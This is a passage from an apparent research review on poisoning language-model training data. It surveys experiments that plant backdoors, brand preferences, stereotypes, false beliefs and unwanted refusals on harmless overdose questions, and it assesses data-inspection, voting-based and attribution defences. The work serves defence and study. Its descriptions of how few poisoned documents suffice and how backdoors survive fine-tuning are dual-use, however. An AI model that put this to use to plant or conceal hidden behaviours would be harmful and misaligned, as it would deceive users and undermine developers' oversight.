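With p at 0.07%, the formula gives 2.2%, but the observed figure was 1.4% because some prompts produced the command more than once. The best-of-32 measure makes a rare event look much more common. Hu and colleagues defend it on the grounds that an agent in public use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is reasonable for a command that could take over a computer, but the single-try figure is more informative for a slanted answer, because someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines usually asks once.

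The two effects also have different baselines. A clean agent never issues the command, so even 22 cases in 32,000 (about 0.07%) stand out. A clean model already favours the attacker's brand about half the time, and a change of 0.07 points would be far too small for Graf and colleagues to detect, so by their standard the command had practically disappeared too.

The measure cannot explain the results at a poison rate of 0.1%, where the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in half of all single tries with the ordinary trigger, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept only 2.6 points of its brand preference. One possible reason is that later training rarely includes the trigger, so it has little chance to correct the model's response to it. A general preference may be easier to weaken because any balanced comparison in the fine-tuning data could work against it.

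But a trigger does not guarantee that a planted behavior survives later training. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, and it did not measurably persist, though the trigger still often made the models incoherent. In the same study, preferences and false beliefs planted without a trigger did survive. Triggers may help, but they cannot fully explain why some planted behaviors survive.

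There is stronger evidence that the form of the poison matters, because Hu and colleagues tested it directly. They compared sample conversations, in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command, with ordinary prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent's best-of-32 rate was 92.7% after training on the prose and 3.2% after training on the conversations. On single tries, the rates were 50.9% for the prose and 0.1% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives a model a belief it can apply in new situations, while the conversations teach a habit that later training easily overwrites. They did not test this explanation separately.

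The poison that Graf and colleagues used was closer to Hu and colleagues' sample conversations than to their documents. Removing the labels that marked who was speaking did not help the preference survive. At 0.1%, the 1.3-billion model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one. But even without labels, the text was still a question followed by an answer, and it was repetitive. At roughly 50 tokens per exchange, half a million tokens would repeat each of the 40 exchanges about 260 times, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents covered thousands of topics. Variety alone was not enough, since Hu and colleagues' sample conversations covered just as many topics and still did poorly.

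Model size does not explain the difference either. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the preference after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The model sizes in the two studies overlap, and even the 1.7-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 10.9% of single tries with the ordinary trigger. The opposite trends probably result from another difference between the experiments, such as the form of the poison or the content of the later training. Graf and colleagues also used different fine-tuning data from Zhang and colleagues, which could be why only Zhang and colleagues saw a clear preference survive.

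The form of the poison is the best supported of the four candidates, and the trigger is a plausible second. To tell the candidates apart, researchers would have to use varied factual prose to plant a preference that needs no trigger, then track it through later training in models of several sizes. None of these studies ran that test, which would be the most relevant one for slanted chatbot answers.

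### Models hundreds of times larger

Commercial models may be hundreds of times larger than Graf and Hu's, and some of these results are more likely than others to apply to them. The strongest case is for the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that this held as their models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, their largest corpus was 260 billion tokens, so applying the result to a model trained on 10 trillion requires assuming that the pattern continues through a further, nearly fortyfold increase in text.

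How well planted behaviour survives later training is much harder to predict. If the trends in the two experiments continued, a very large model would lose the brand preference completely but be highly vulnerable in the agent experiment. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they had results from only three model sizes and acknowledge that they could not test this. They also point out that many developers now add a stage after pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text. Nobody knows whether that stage makes poison more or less likely to survive.

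Some of the small models also received less training than a commercial model would. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on only about 5% of the source corpus, and they suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn the harmful-request backdoor properly. If so, a more capable model might learn the backdoor more easily, but it would also go through more extensive safety training, which could remove the backdoor.

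Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at different rates in their own large training runs and check which ones remain at the end. Such a test could settle much of this, but no one has published one. The small experiments show that poison in pretraining can affect a finished chatbot, but they do not reliably show how much poison a commercial model would need.

### Why gibberish says little about persuasive falsehoods

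The figure of 250 documents comes entirely from the gibberish attack. Souly and colleagues chose that attack partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into a chatbot. This made it practical to train 72 models, but it also meant testing one of the simplest things a model can learn. After the trigger, the model only has to produce random text, without understanding a subject or keeping an argument consistent.

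An artificial trigger also hardly ever appears outside the poisoned documents, so almost nothing else in the training data teaches the model what should follow it. A false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with all the accurate text about that subject in the training data. Planting a false claim about an obscure medicine is probably easier, but the gibberish experiments don't show how much easier.

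The attacker's goal is also different. A user who receives random characters knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a false answer does harm only if it sounds right. To mislead the patient who asks about medicines A and B, the chatbot would have to call the combination safe in many wordings, explain why when asked, and still sound like a competent assistant, none of which the perplexity measure tests.

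Success with gibberish did not predict success with more demanding behaviour, even within one study. Zhang and colleagues used the same models, poison rate and later training for all their attacks. The gibberish backdoor worked almost every time, but the harmful-request backdoor, which required a coherent reply, failed.

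## Experiments that poison later training

The effect of poisoning web text may not survive fine-tuning. Poisoning the fine-tuning data avoids much of that problem because less training follows, but fewer outsiders can reach that data.

Researchers have poisoned example answers, preference ratings, votes from users and text written by another model. They always tested the poisoned data on models or copies of models that they had trained themselves, usually with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

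### Example answers

An attacker could reach example answers by working for a contractor or by publishing a dataset that developers download.

The idea dates from at least 2023. That year, according to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed that 100 poisoned examples could make T5, an older language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Shu and colleagues used poisoned example answers the same year to make models include a brand name in their replies.

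Souly and colleagues tested whether more clean data would protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each dataset mixed ordinary questions and answers with harmful questions. Half of the harmful questions had refusals as answers, and the other half had the trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

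The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the service that lets customers fine-tune their own copies. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama, possibly because OpenAI uses a different, unpublished training method. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. This worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Ninety examples are less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. The pattern may not be universal, since in one 2026 experiment success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

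The developer's settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each example moves a model's weights. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. An outside attacker would not normally know this setting, so they could not be sure how many examples to plant.

Clean training after the poison can still remove the backdoor. In Llama, it had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But this test, like a similar one on Pythia, used examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into some of Anthropic's Claude models. Those backdoors, however, survived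 standard later training, especially in the larger models.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that a developer might use an attacker's dataset because it raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They poisoned training data for three benchmarks and fine-tuned two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. They varied whether the attacker controlled the training data, the benchmark's own questions or both. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the planted behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of new test prompts.

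One of the benchmarks measures whether a model answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects instead of refusing them. Wu and colleagues built a training set of 13,300 examples. In 266 of them, a harmless question about self-harm recovery or drug overdoses is followed by a refusal. After training on this set, the smaller model scored 90 on the benchmark, compared with 53 for a model fine-tuned only on general examples, but it refused 92% of harmless questions on the two targeted subjects. The benchmark did not cover those subjects, so a developer who looked only at the score would have had good reason to keep the dataset.

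Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not test whether developers would use such data. The example is still a more realistic threat to a chatbot's users than a backdoor with a secret phrase, because anyone who asks about overdoses could set it off.

### Preference ratings

A rating tells the model which of two answers is better without stating what a good answer would be. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, and calculates how much more or less likely each answer has become:

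change(answer) = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [change(preferred answer) − change(rejected answer)])

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the setting β controls how strongly the gap between the two answers counts. The loss falls as the gap widens, even if the preferred answer remains unlikely. Suppose the preferred answer's probability rises from one in a million to two in a million while the rejected answer's probability falls a hundredfold. The model now clearly favours the first answer over the second, but it will nearly always write something else.

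This may explain why a rating attack by Wu and colleagues only partly worked. They poisoned 10% of a public set of preference pairs, then used the set to train two models that already had some training as assistants. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer expressed a negative view of artificial intelligence that the user had not asked for, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view.

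| | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs on which the model favoured the planted answer, before | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Answers to new prompts with the planted view, before | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned nearly all the poisoned pairs but usually did not express the planted view when writing their own answers. In the sentiment benchmark from the same paper, example answers about the same subject worked almost every time at the same poison rate. But in that task the model only had to label a text as positive, neutral or negative, which is much easier than writing a slanted answer, so the comparison is not fair.

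Even 7% would matter in a popular chatbot, and the attack works almost like a bias with no trigger, since any question about AI can bring it out. But one poisoned pair in ten is a large share. The attacker also wrote both answers in each pair, as the publisher of a preference dataset could. A paid rater who only chooses between answers the model wrote would have much less control.

### Votes from ordinary users

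Users have even less control. They decide what to ask and whether to press thumbs-up, but the chatbot writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker with only those powers could plant a false belief.

Before the attacker can vote for a false statement, the model has to produce it some of the time. Hillel and colleagues did this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false one in 43% of 150 tries, which suggests that this step would work on a commercial model. For the training on votes, they used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, instead of GPT-5, and checked the results on another model of similar size.

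The main experiments used 2,000 rated answers. The attacker voted on 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The training method, KTO, makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, and it does not need paired answers. The researchers then asked the model questions without telling it to choose at random.

When the model had to choose between two given answers, it chose the claim that an invented animal exists 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. The rate at which it chose false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. The 51% is about what guessing would give, so the votes may not have given the model a firm belief in the false answer, though they had clearly weakened its preference for the true one.

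The false claims had no noticeable effect at this dose on answers to open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. There was still no noticeable effect when Hillel and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, the model repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Putting the false answers directly into the training data was far more effective than poisoning the ratings, and 200 of them were enough to make the model repeat the claim in 93% of its answers.

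Votes worked better at changing something the model already did. In another test, an attacker's 200 votes for code that skipped a security check led the model to write such code in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour one familiar behaviour over another is easier than making it accept a new fact. In the invented case of medicines A and B, attackers might therefore do better by rewarding answers that omit the bleeding warning than by trying to plant a new claim of safety.

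The paper claims that the attack also works with DPO, but with the same data, the planted claim about the invented animal appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the results with KTO, although 11% is far below 51% or 65%. Whether votes are dangerous may depend heavily on how a developer trains on them.

Adding honest votes did little to help. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But the honest votes were about other subjects, so none counted against the false claim. In a public chatbot, other users might give the same false answer a thumbs-down, though few would if the subject was obscure. The simulation also accepted every vote, whereas a real provider might discard hundreds of similar votes from one account.

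Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 post about sycophancy in its model GPT-4o as an example of a provider updating a model based on users' reactions.

### Text written by another model

Developers often have one model write training text for another. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset of this kind that looks normal. The idea is based on subliminal learning, a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that a model can pass on a trait through data that does not mention it.

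*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats. They found this reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model.

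One explanation is that the same weights produce both words and numbers, so making "cat" more likely can slightly change which digits the model tends to produce. Training a student model to copy those digits may then change its weights in a way that also makes "cat" more likely.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in open models. It depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA uses

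W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

where B and A are two much thinner tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. The trait passed on best at middle ranks, which differed from one animal to another. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

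The student also needed the same pre-prompt as in training to show the trait fully. For example, one student named wolves in 50% of its answers with its original pre-prompt and 13% without one, compared with 9% before training. A new pre-prompt might therefore remove such a trait by accident. But OpenAI has not said how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models.

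In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on social stereotypes, which are more harmful than a fondness for wolves, through more realistic text. They weakened a teacher model's safety training, instructed the model to treat a stereotype as fact, and had it write stories, computer code or maths solutions. They then filtered out anything that mentioned the group in question, even indirectly, and fine-tuned students on what was left.

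They measured the result with BBQ, a test whose questions do not contain enough information to answer. A question might ask which of two people would make a better leader, and the right answer is "unknown". The score is

bias score = tendency to choose the stereotyped answer × (1 − accuracy) × 100

so a model that always answers "unknown" scores zero. This table shows how far the score rose, averaged over four stereotypes, when each student learned from a teacher in its own model family:

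| Student | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | +16.4 | +5.5 |

These averages somewhat overstate the effect, because Cho and colleagues used each student's highest score at any point in training. In a separate comparison at fixed points, the score of the Llama student trained on stories rose by 21.6 after three passes through the data and 22.0 after six. With code, the rise shrank from 13.2 to 4.5, so that effect may not be stable. Training on maths had no meaningful effect, perhaps because a correct solution leaves little room for variation.

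The stereotypes also appeared in open answers. Before training, GPT-4o judged about 20% of the Llama students' answers to be biased. Training on the planted stories raised that by 26 points for religion, 50 for race and 62 for poverty. When Cho and colleagues tried to plant the opposite of each stereotype, the rise was only 2 to 5 points. This gap suggests that the method mostly strengthens leanings the model already had, though they argue that it adds a new bias instead of exposing an old one. If it does depend on existing leanings, it would be a poor way to plant a claim about two obscure medicines, on which a model has none.

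An attacker would also need a compromised teacher model from the same family as the target. The Mistral student's average rise in bias fell from 19.3 points to 6.6 when the text came from a Llama teacher, and the OLMo student became slightly less biased. Text from an ordinary teacher reduced bias in the Llama student. Developers who train new models on their own older models' output do use a teacher from the same family, but an outsider would first have to corrupt the older model.

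Cho and colleagues suggest screening a dataset by giving a model a stereotype as an instruction and checking whether this makes the dataset's text unusually likely. The check caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and flagged none of the 12 neutral ones. It found the religious stereotype in all six datasets that carried it, but the gender stereotype in only one of six. The person checking also has to suspect the right stereotype and needs a suitable model for the comparison.

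Nief and colleagues studied simple preferences in number lists, so their finding about LoRA does not show whether training all the weights would also remove a stereotype carried by stories. The answer matters because large developers generally do not publish how they fine-tune their main chatbots.

### Access, reach and realism

| Route | Access an outsider needs | Users it could reach | Closest test to a real chatbot |
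|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | A job with a contractor, or a public dataset that developers use | Everyone who uses the trained version | Backdoors in private copies of GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Preference ratings | Control of both answers in many pairs | Everyone who uses the trained version | Slanted answers in models of 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, with 10% of pairs poisoned |
| Users' votes | An ordinary account | Everyone who uses the trained version | Simulated votes on 7-billion-parameter models |
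| Model-written text | A synthetic dataset that developers use, preferably from the target's model family | Users of every model trained on it | Stereotypes, mostly in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters |

Voting is the easiest route for an attacker because anyone with an account can do it, but it had some of the weakest results. Votes hardly changed what a model said about facts in open answers. Poisoned example answers worked far more reliably, although the attacker has to get them into a dataset that a developer will choose. The GPT-3.5-turbo tests come closest to a commercial system, but the researchers were paying customers who poisoned their own copies of the model, and no other user received answers from those copies.

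Most of these experiments also poisoned one stage of training and tested the model straight afterwards. A commercial chatbot may go through several rounds of training on example answers, ratings and safety, and a behaviour planted early would have to survive the later rounds. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the poison's effect, for the same model and amount of poison, than to a forecast for a public chatbot.

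The evidence is thinnest on whether an outsider could reach a large developer's private data. None of these studies tested whether a bad example could get past a contractor's reviewers or a false vote past a provider's checks. Public datasets are a more visible route, since Anthropic lists datasets from Hugging Face among its sources for Claude Opus 5. The list doesn't show that Anthropic uses any of them for example answers or would accept a newly published one. Developers could test these routes more safely than outsiders could, by submitting harmless marked examples through their own vendors and feedback buttons and counting how many reach training.

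## Tests of methods that inspect training data

A developer who finds poison before training can delete it, but after training the only sure remedy may be to retrain the model. Each inspection method relies on some difference between poisoned and clean text, so it misses poison that lacks that difference. A developer would first check where a text came from, while the crawler's copy of the page is still complete, and then examine its words and meaning.

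### Who could have written it, and when

A web page's provenance record could include who can post there. Graf and colleagues propose that developers flag pages where strangers can post without an account, or give those pages less weight in training. Combining their two counts of pages with comments suggests that this would affect only about 0.8% of all pages. It would not cover comments from registered accounts.

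Provenance records are most useful against sources the developer already distrusts. A developer can exclude a known propaganda site by its address, but this doesn't exclude copies of its articles on other sites. Provenance records also wouldn't expose a false example answer from a contractor, because they show who supplied a text, not whether it is true.

Developers could also compare saved copies of a page over time. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier if new user comments have appeared since the previous crawl. This check detects only changes, so it misses a page that was already false when the crawler first saved it. It would also flag many harmless pages, since busy forums gain comments every day.

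They also propose separating comments from the main text during extraction. A developer could then drop all comments, or score them for quality and age separately from the rest of the page. This looks practical because one program, WordPress, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments. Dropping comments would stop the attack that Graf and colleagues studied wherever the software recognised the comments, but it would also remove honest discussion. Separate scoring is less certain to help, since a quality classifier may give a high score to a well-written falsehood. Neither method would catch a false claim in the main text, such as a malicious Wikipedia edit or a paid article.

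Graf and colleagues did not test any of these filters, so there are no figures for how much poisoned text the filters would remove or how much good text they would remove with it.

### What the text contains

Once a program has extracted the text, a developer can look for words that occur unusually often. The program compares the suspect dataset with a trusted one:

frequency ratio = count in the suspect dataset ÷ count in the trusted dataset

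If an invented word appears 200 times in the suspect dataset and never in the trusted one, the program treats the zero as a one and gets a ratio of 200. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Phantom Transfer* on a fine-tuning dataset with a nonsense trigger word. The method found all the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. Among datasets meant to change a model's behaviour broadly, it found every example in one designed to give a model Hitler's persona, but none in one about Israeli dishes.

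Poison made of ordinary words at ordinary frequencies has no such signal. In the hypothetical example of medicines A and B, the attacker's forum posts might make the two names more common than in older data, but a legitimate news report about the medicines could do the same.

A language model can also read the examples and judge their meaning. In a basic version of this test, GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed whatever matched them. It found all the examples with the nonsense trigger. When the researchers gave it a description of the attack in advance, which a real developer would not have, it also found the whole dataset about Israeli dishes, with no false alarms.

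The model that checks the training data has to detect something wrong in the text. If it has never learned that A and B cause bleeding when taken together, it has no basis for flagging a post that calls the combination safe. A model trained on the same forum posts might even classify the claim as true.

False alarms are a bigger problem in pretraining, where there is far more text to check. The basic version flagged 7.8% of a clean fine-tuning dataset. At that rate, it would flag 78 million documents in a clean corpus of 1 billion. A developer might accept discarding that many, but people could not check them all to find 250 poisoned documents.

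The remaining methods look for patterns across the whole dataset. A program turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embeddings of poisoned examples with a common purpose may lie close together. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and looks for a group that stands apart. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the examples vary most and flags those furthest along it. SPECTRE does something similar with statistics that outliers distort less. Isolation forest splits the data at random points and flags examples that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. These methods can miss poisoned examples that are as varied as the clean text, because such examples may not form a group. They can also flag harmless questions about a rare disease, which may well form one.

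Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, including word counts, a model that reads the data, and these four methods. None reliably removed a hidden preference, though the researchers did not formally test human reviewers.

### Does a fixed number of examples suffice?

That attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues had found that adding clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

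Both results can be right, since clean examples may weaken a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also had no trigger, yet before fine-tuning they seemed to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues poisoned at most 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, whereas this comparison poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data and tested one model and one preference.

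There is good evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for some backdoors, regardless of the size of the training set, but not for poisoning in general. This matters for defence because adding clean data weakens poison only if the poison's effect depends on its share of the training data.

### A defence with a proof

One family of defences has a mathematical guarantee and works without detecting poisoned documents. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash function computes a number from each document alone, and that number decides which part the document goes into, so adding a new document cannot move any of the others. All the models answer the same question, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. Since a planted document enters only one part, it can change at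 most one model's vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether medicines A and B are safe together, and 620 say no while 380 say yes. Each vote that the attacker changes takes one from "no" and adds one to "yes", which narrows the gap by two:

poisoned documents tolerated = (620 − 380) ÷ 2 = 120

If 120 votes change, the result is 500 to 500, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. If that rule favours "yes", the guarantee covers only 119 documents. Altering an existing document counts as two changes because it removes one document and adds another, possibly in a different part, so the guarantee covers about 60 alterations.

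The guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

The proof assumes, very pessimistically, that a single planted document can control a model's vote. If the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment were scattered at random, they would land in about 221 of the 1,000 parts, more than the 120 that the proof covers. But the correct answer would probably still win, because most of those parts would contain only one planted document, and in that experiment even 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor.

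The drawback is that each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on two standard image-recognition tasks. The last column shows how many images an attacker could add or remove before fewer than half the test images were both correctly labelled and covered by the guarantee.

| Task | Models | Training images for each | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
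|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small colour photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small colour photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so simple that models trained on 50 images each can vote accurately. When the models were trained on 50 photographs each, their vote was wrong more than half the time, so the typical photograph had no guarantee.

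Language is much harder to learn than either task. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among 1,000 models would give each 10 billion, enough to train a model with 500 million parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is smaller than any model Souly and colleagues trained, and a vote among such models could hardly replace a commercial chatbot.

Later versions offer better guarantees for the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes one that uses each training example in several models according to a fixed plan. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Much stronger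 guarantees would then have to come from models that need less data.

### Voting on generated text

Voting among models is more difficult for chatbots because they write sentences instead of choosing between two labels. Changing one word can change everything after it, and models that agree on the substance may split the vote by wording it differently. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore calculate separate guarantees that the answer will not change at all and that a particular harmful output will not appear.

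They tested the second on agents that choose which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, so each copy trained on 100. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this fine-tuning. However, running the 500 copies one after another on one chip raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

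The guarantees for ordinary text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of a model, each on a separate part of a set of preference pairs. A simple vote among the copies guaranteed, on average, only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned pair, and less than one token against nine. More elaborate voting helped, but the best result against one poisoned pair was about eight tokens.

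Voting worked better against an actual attack than these figures suggest. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers, an attack involving Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote.

These guarantees apply only to fine-tuning. In the test with software tools, all 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could have affected every vote.

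### From a bad answer back to a document

If poison gets past inspection and someone notices a false answer, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. The direct test is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody could do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of a document on an answer ≈ g(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

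Each g is a gradient, which describes how small changes in the weights would make that text more or less likely. H is a table that describes the curvature of the model's training error as its weights change. A high score suggests that learning the document also made the answer more likely. For a model with 1 billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula assumes that training continued until the error could fall no further, which is rarely true of language models.

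In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such approximations find the sentences from which a model learned a fact. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and checked which facts the models had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, along with some that mentioned only one, and trained new models. If a new model did not learn a fact, the original model had probably learned it from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences near the top.

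On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For the model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%, and with one method about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one half. A sentence that mentions Warsaw but not Poland may well have influenced the model, but it would not help a developer find the source of a false claim.

Deleting the relevant sentences often failed to remove a fact. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported, and a model trained without the relevant sentences lost only 261 of them. The search may have missed sentences that used other names, and a model can also guess a fact from related ones. A developer who deleted every page that endorsed A and B together and then retrained the model could not be certain that the false answer would disappear.

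Results from larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the task a "fundamental open problem". Their method adjusts a copy of the model to make the answer more or less likely, then measures which training texts the copy predicts differently. They report that it outperforms earlier methods, but this does not show that it would work on a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens.

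Poisoning may be especially hard to trace because attackers repeat the same false claim in many documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that repeated facts and distracting documents make tracing less accurate. If 250 documents contain the same false claim, removing one leaves 249, so each may appear to have little influence.

Keyword search is a simple alternative. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments by Chang and colleagues in which it was better than an influence method at finding documents that state a given fact. A developer investigating the answer about A and B could search the corpus for pages that name both medicines. This would find pages that make the claim but would not show which of them had changed the model.

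Tracing has worked much better on small fine-tuning datasets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples, of which 5% were poisoned. They then ranked the examples by their likely influence on a bad answer. With older methods, at most 10% of the top 100 were poisoned, compared with 5% expected by chance. Their new method compares each example with the bad answer, using the model's internal state just before it answers and how that state would have to change to produce the first token. At least 99.9% of its top 100 were poisoned.

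The poisoned examples shared a trigger, which probably made them easier to match than false claims worded in many different ways. The method also stores information about every training example, which is easy for 5,000 examples but much harder for billions of documents. Investigators can use it only after someone has seen a bad answer, and a model with a backdoor may never give one during testing.

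Tracing also requires the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an auditor of an open model may not have access to it, and that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part.

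## Tests of methods that inspect finished models

An inspector without access to the training data can only examine the model itself. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. *ToxScreen* tested about 800 models with planted backdoors, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and their average benchmark scores were within about 2.5% of those of clean models.

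Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token triggers is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10^14

Testing all these phrases at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years, but an inspector may not need the exact one. One ToxScreen model had a backdoor tied to phrases for Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the planted behaviour.

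### Backdoors that are provably hidden

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors even from an inspector who has all the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises the theorem, which covers certain two-layer networks that consist partly of random numbers. To tell a backdoored network from a clean one, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Finding the trigger would be just as hard, because anyone who found it could detect the backdoor by trying it.

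The theorem provides only limited evidence about chatbots. Experts have not proved that the underlying problems are hard, and a two-layer network is far simpler than a large language model. Later papers extended the idea to some deeper networks and to image models, but none of the results that Khilar lists covers a language model.

The most important limit of these proofs is that the attacker in all of them constructs the weights directly, which someone who posts false claims on a forum cannot do. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor simple enough for a model to learn from poisoned examples is also simple enough for an inspector with the weights to reconstruct. If that is right, the theorem is a reason to distrust models from a dishonest supplier, but it has little bearing on text that outsiders plant in an honest developer's data.

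### Scanning for triggers

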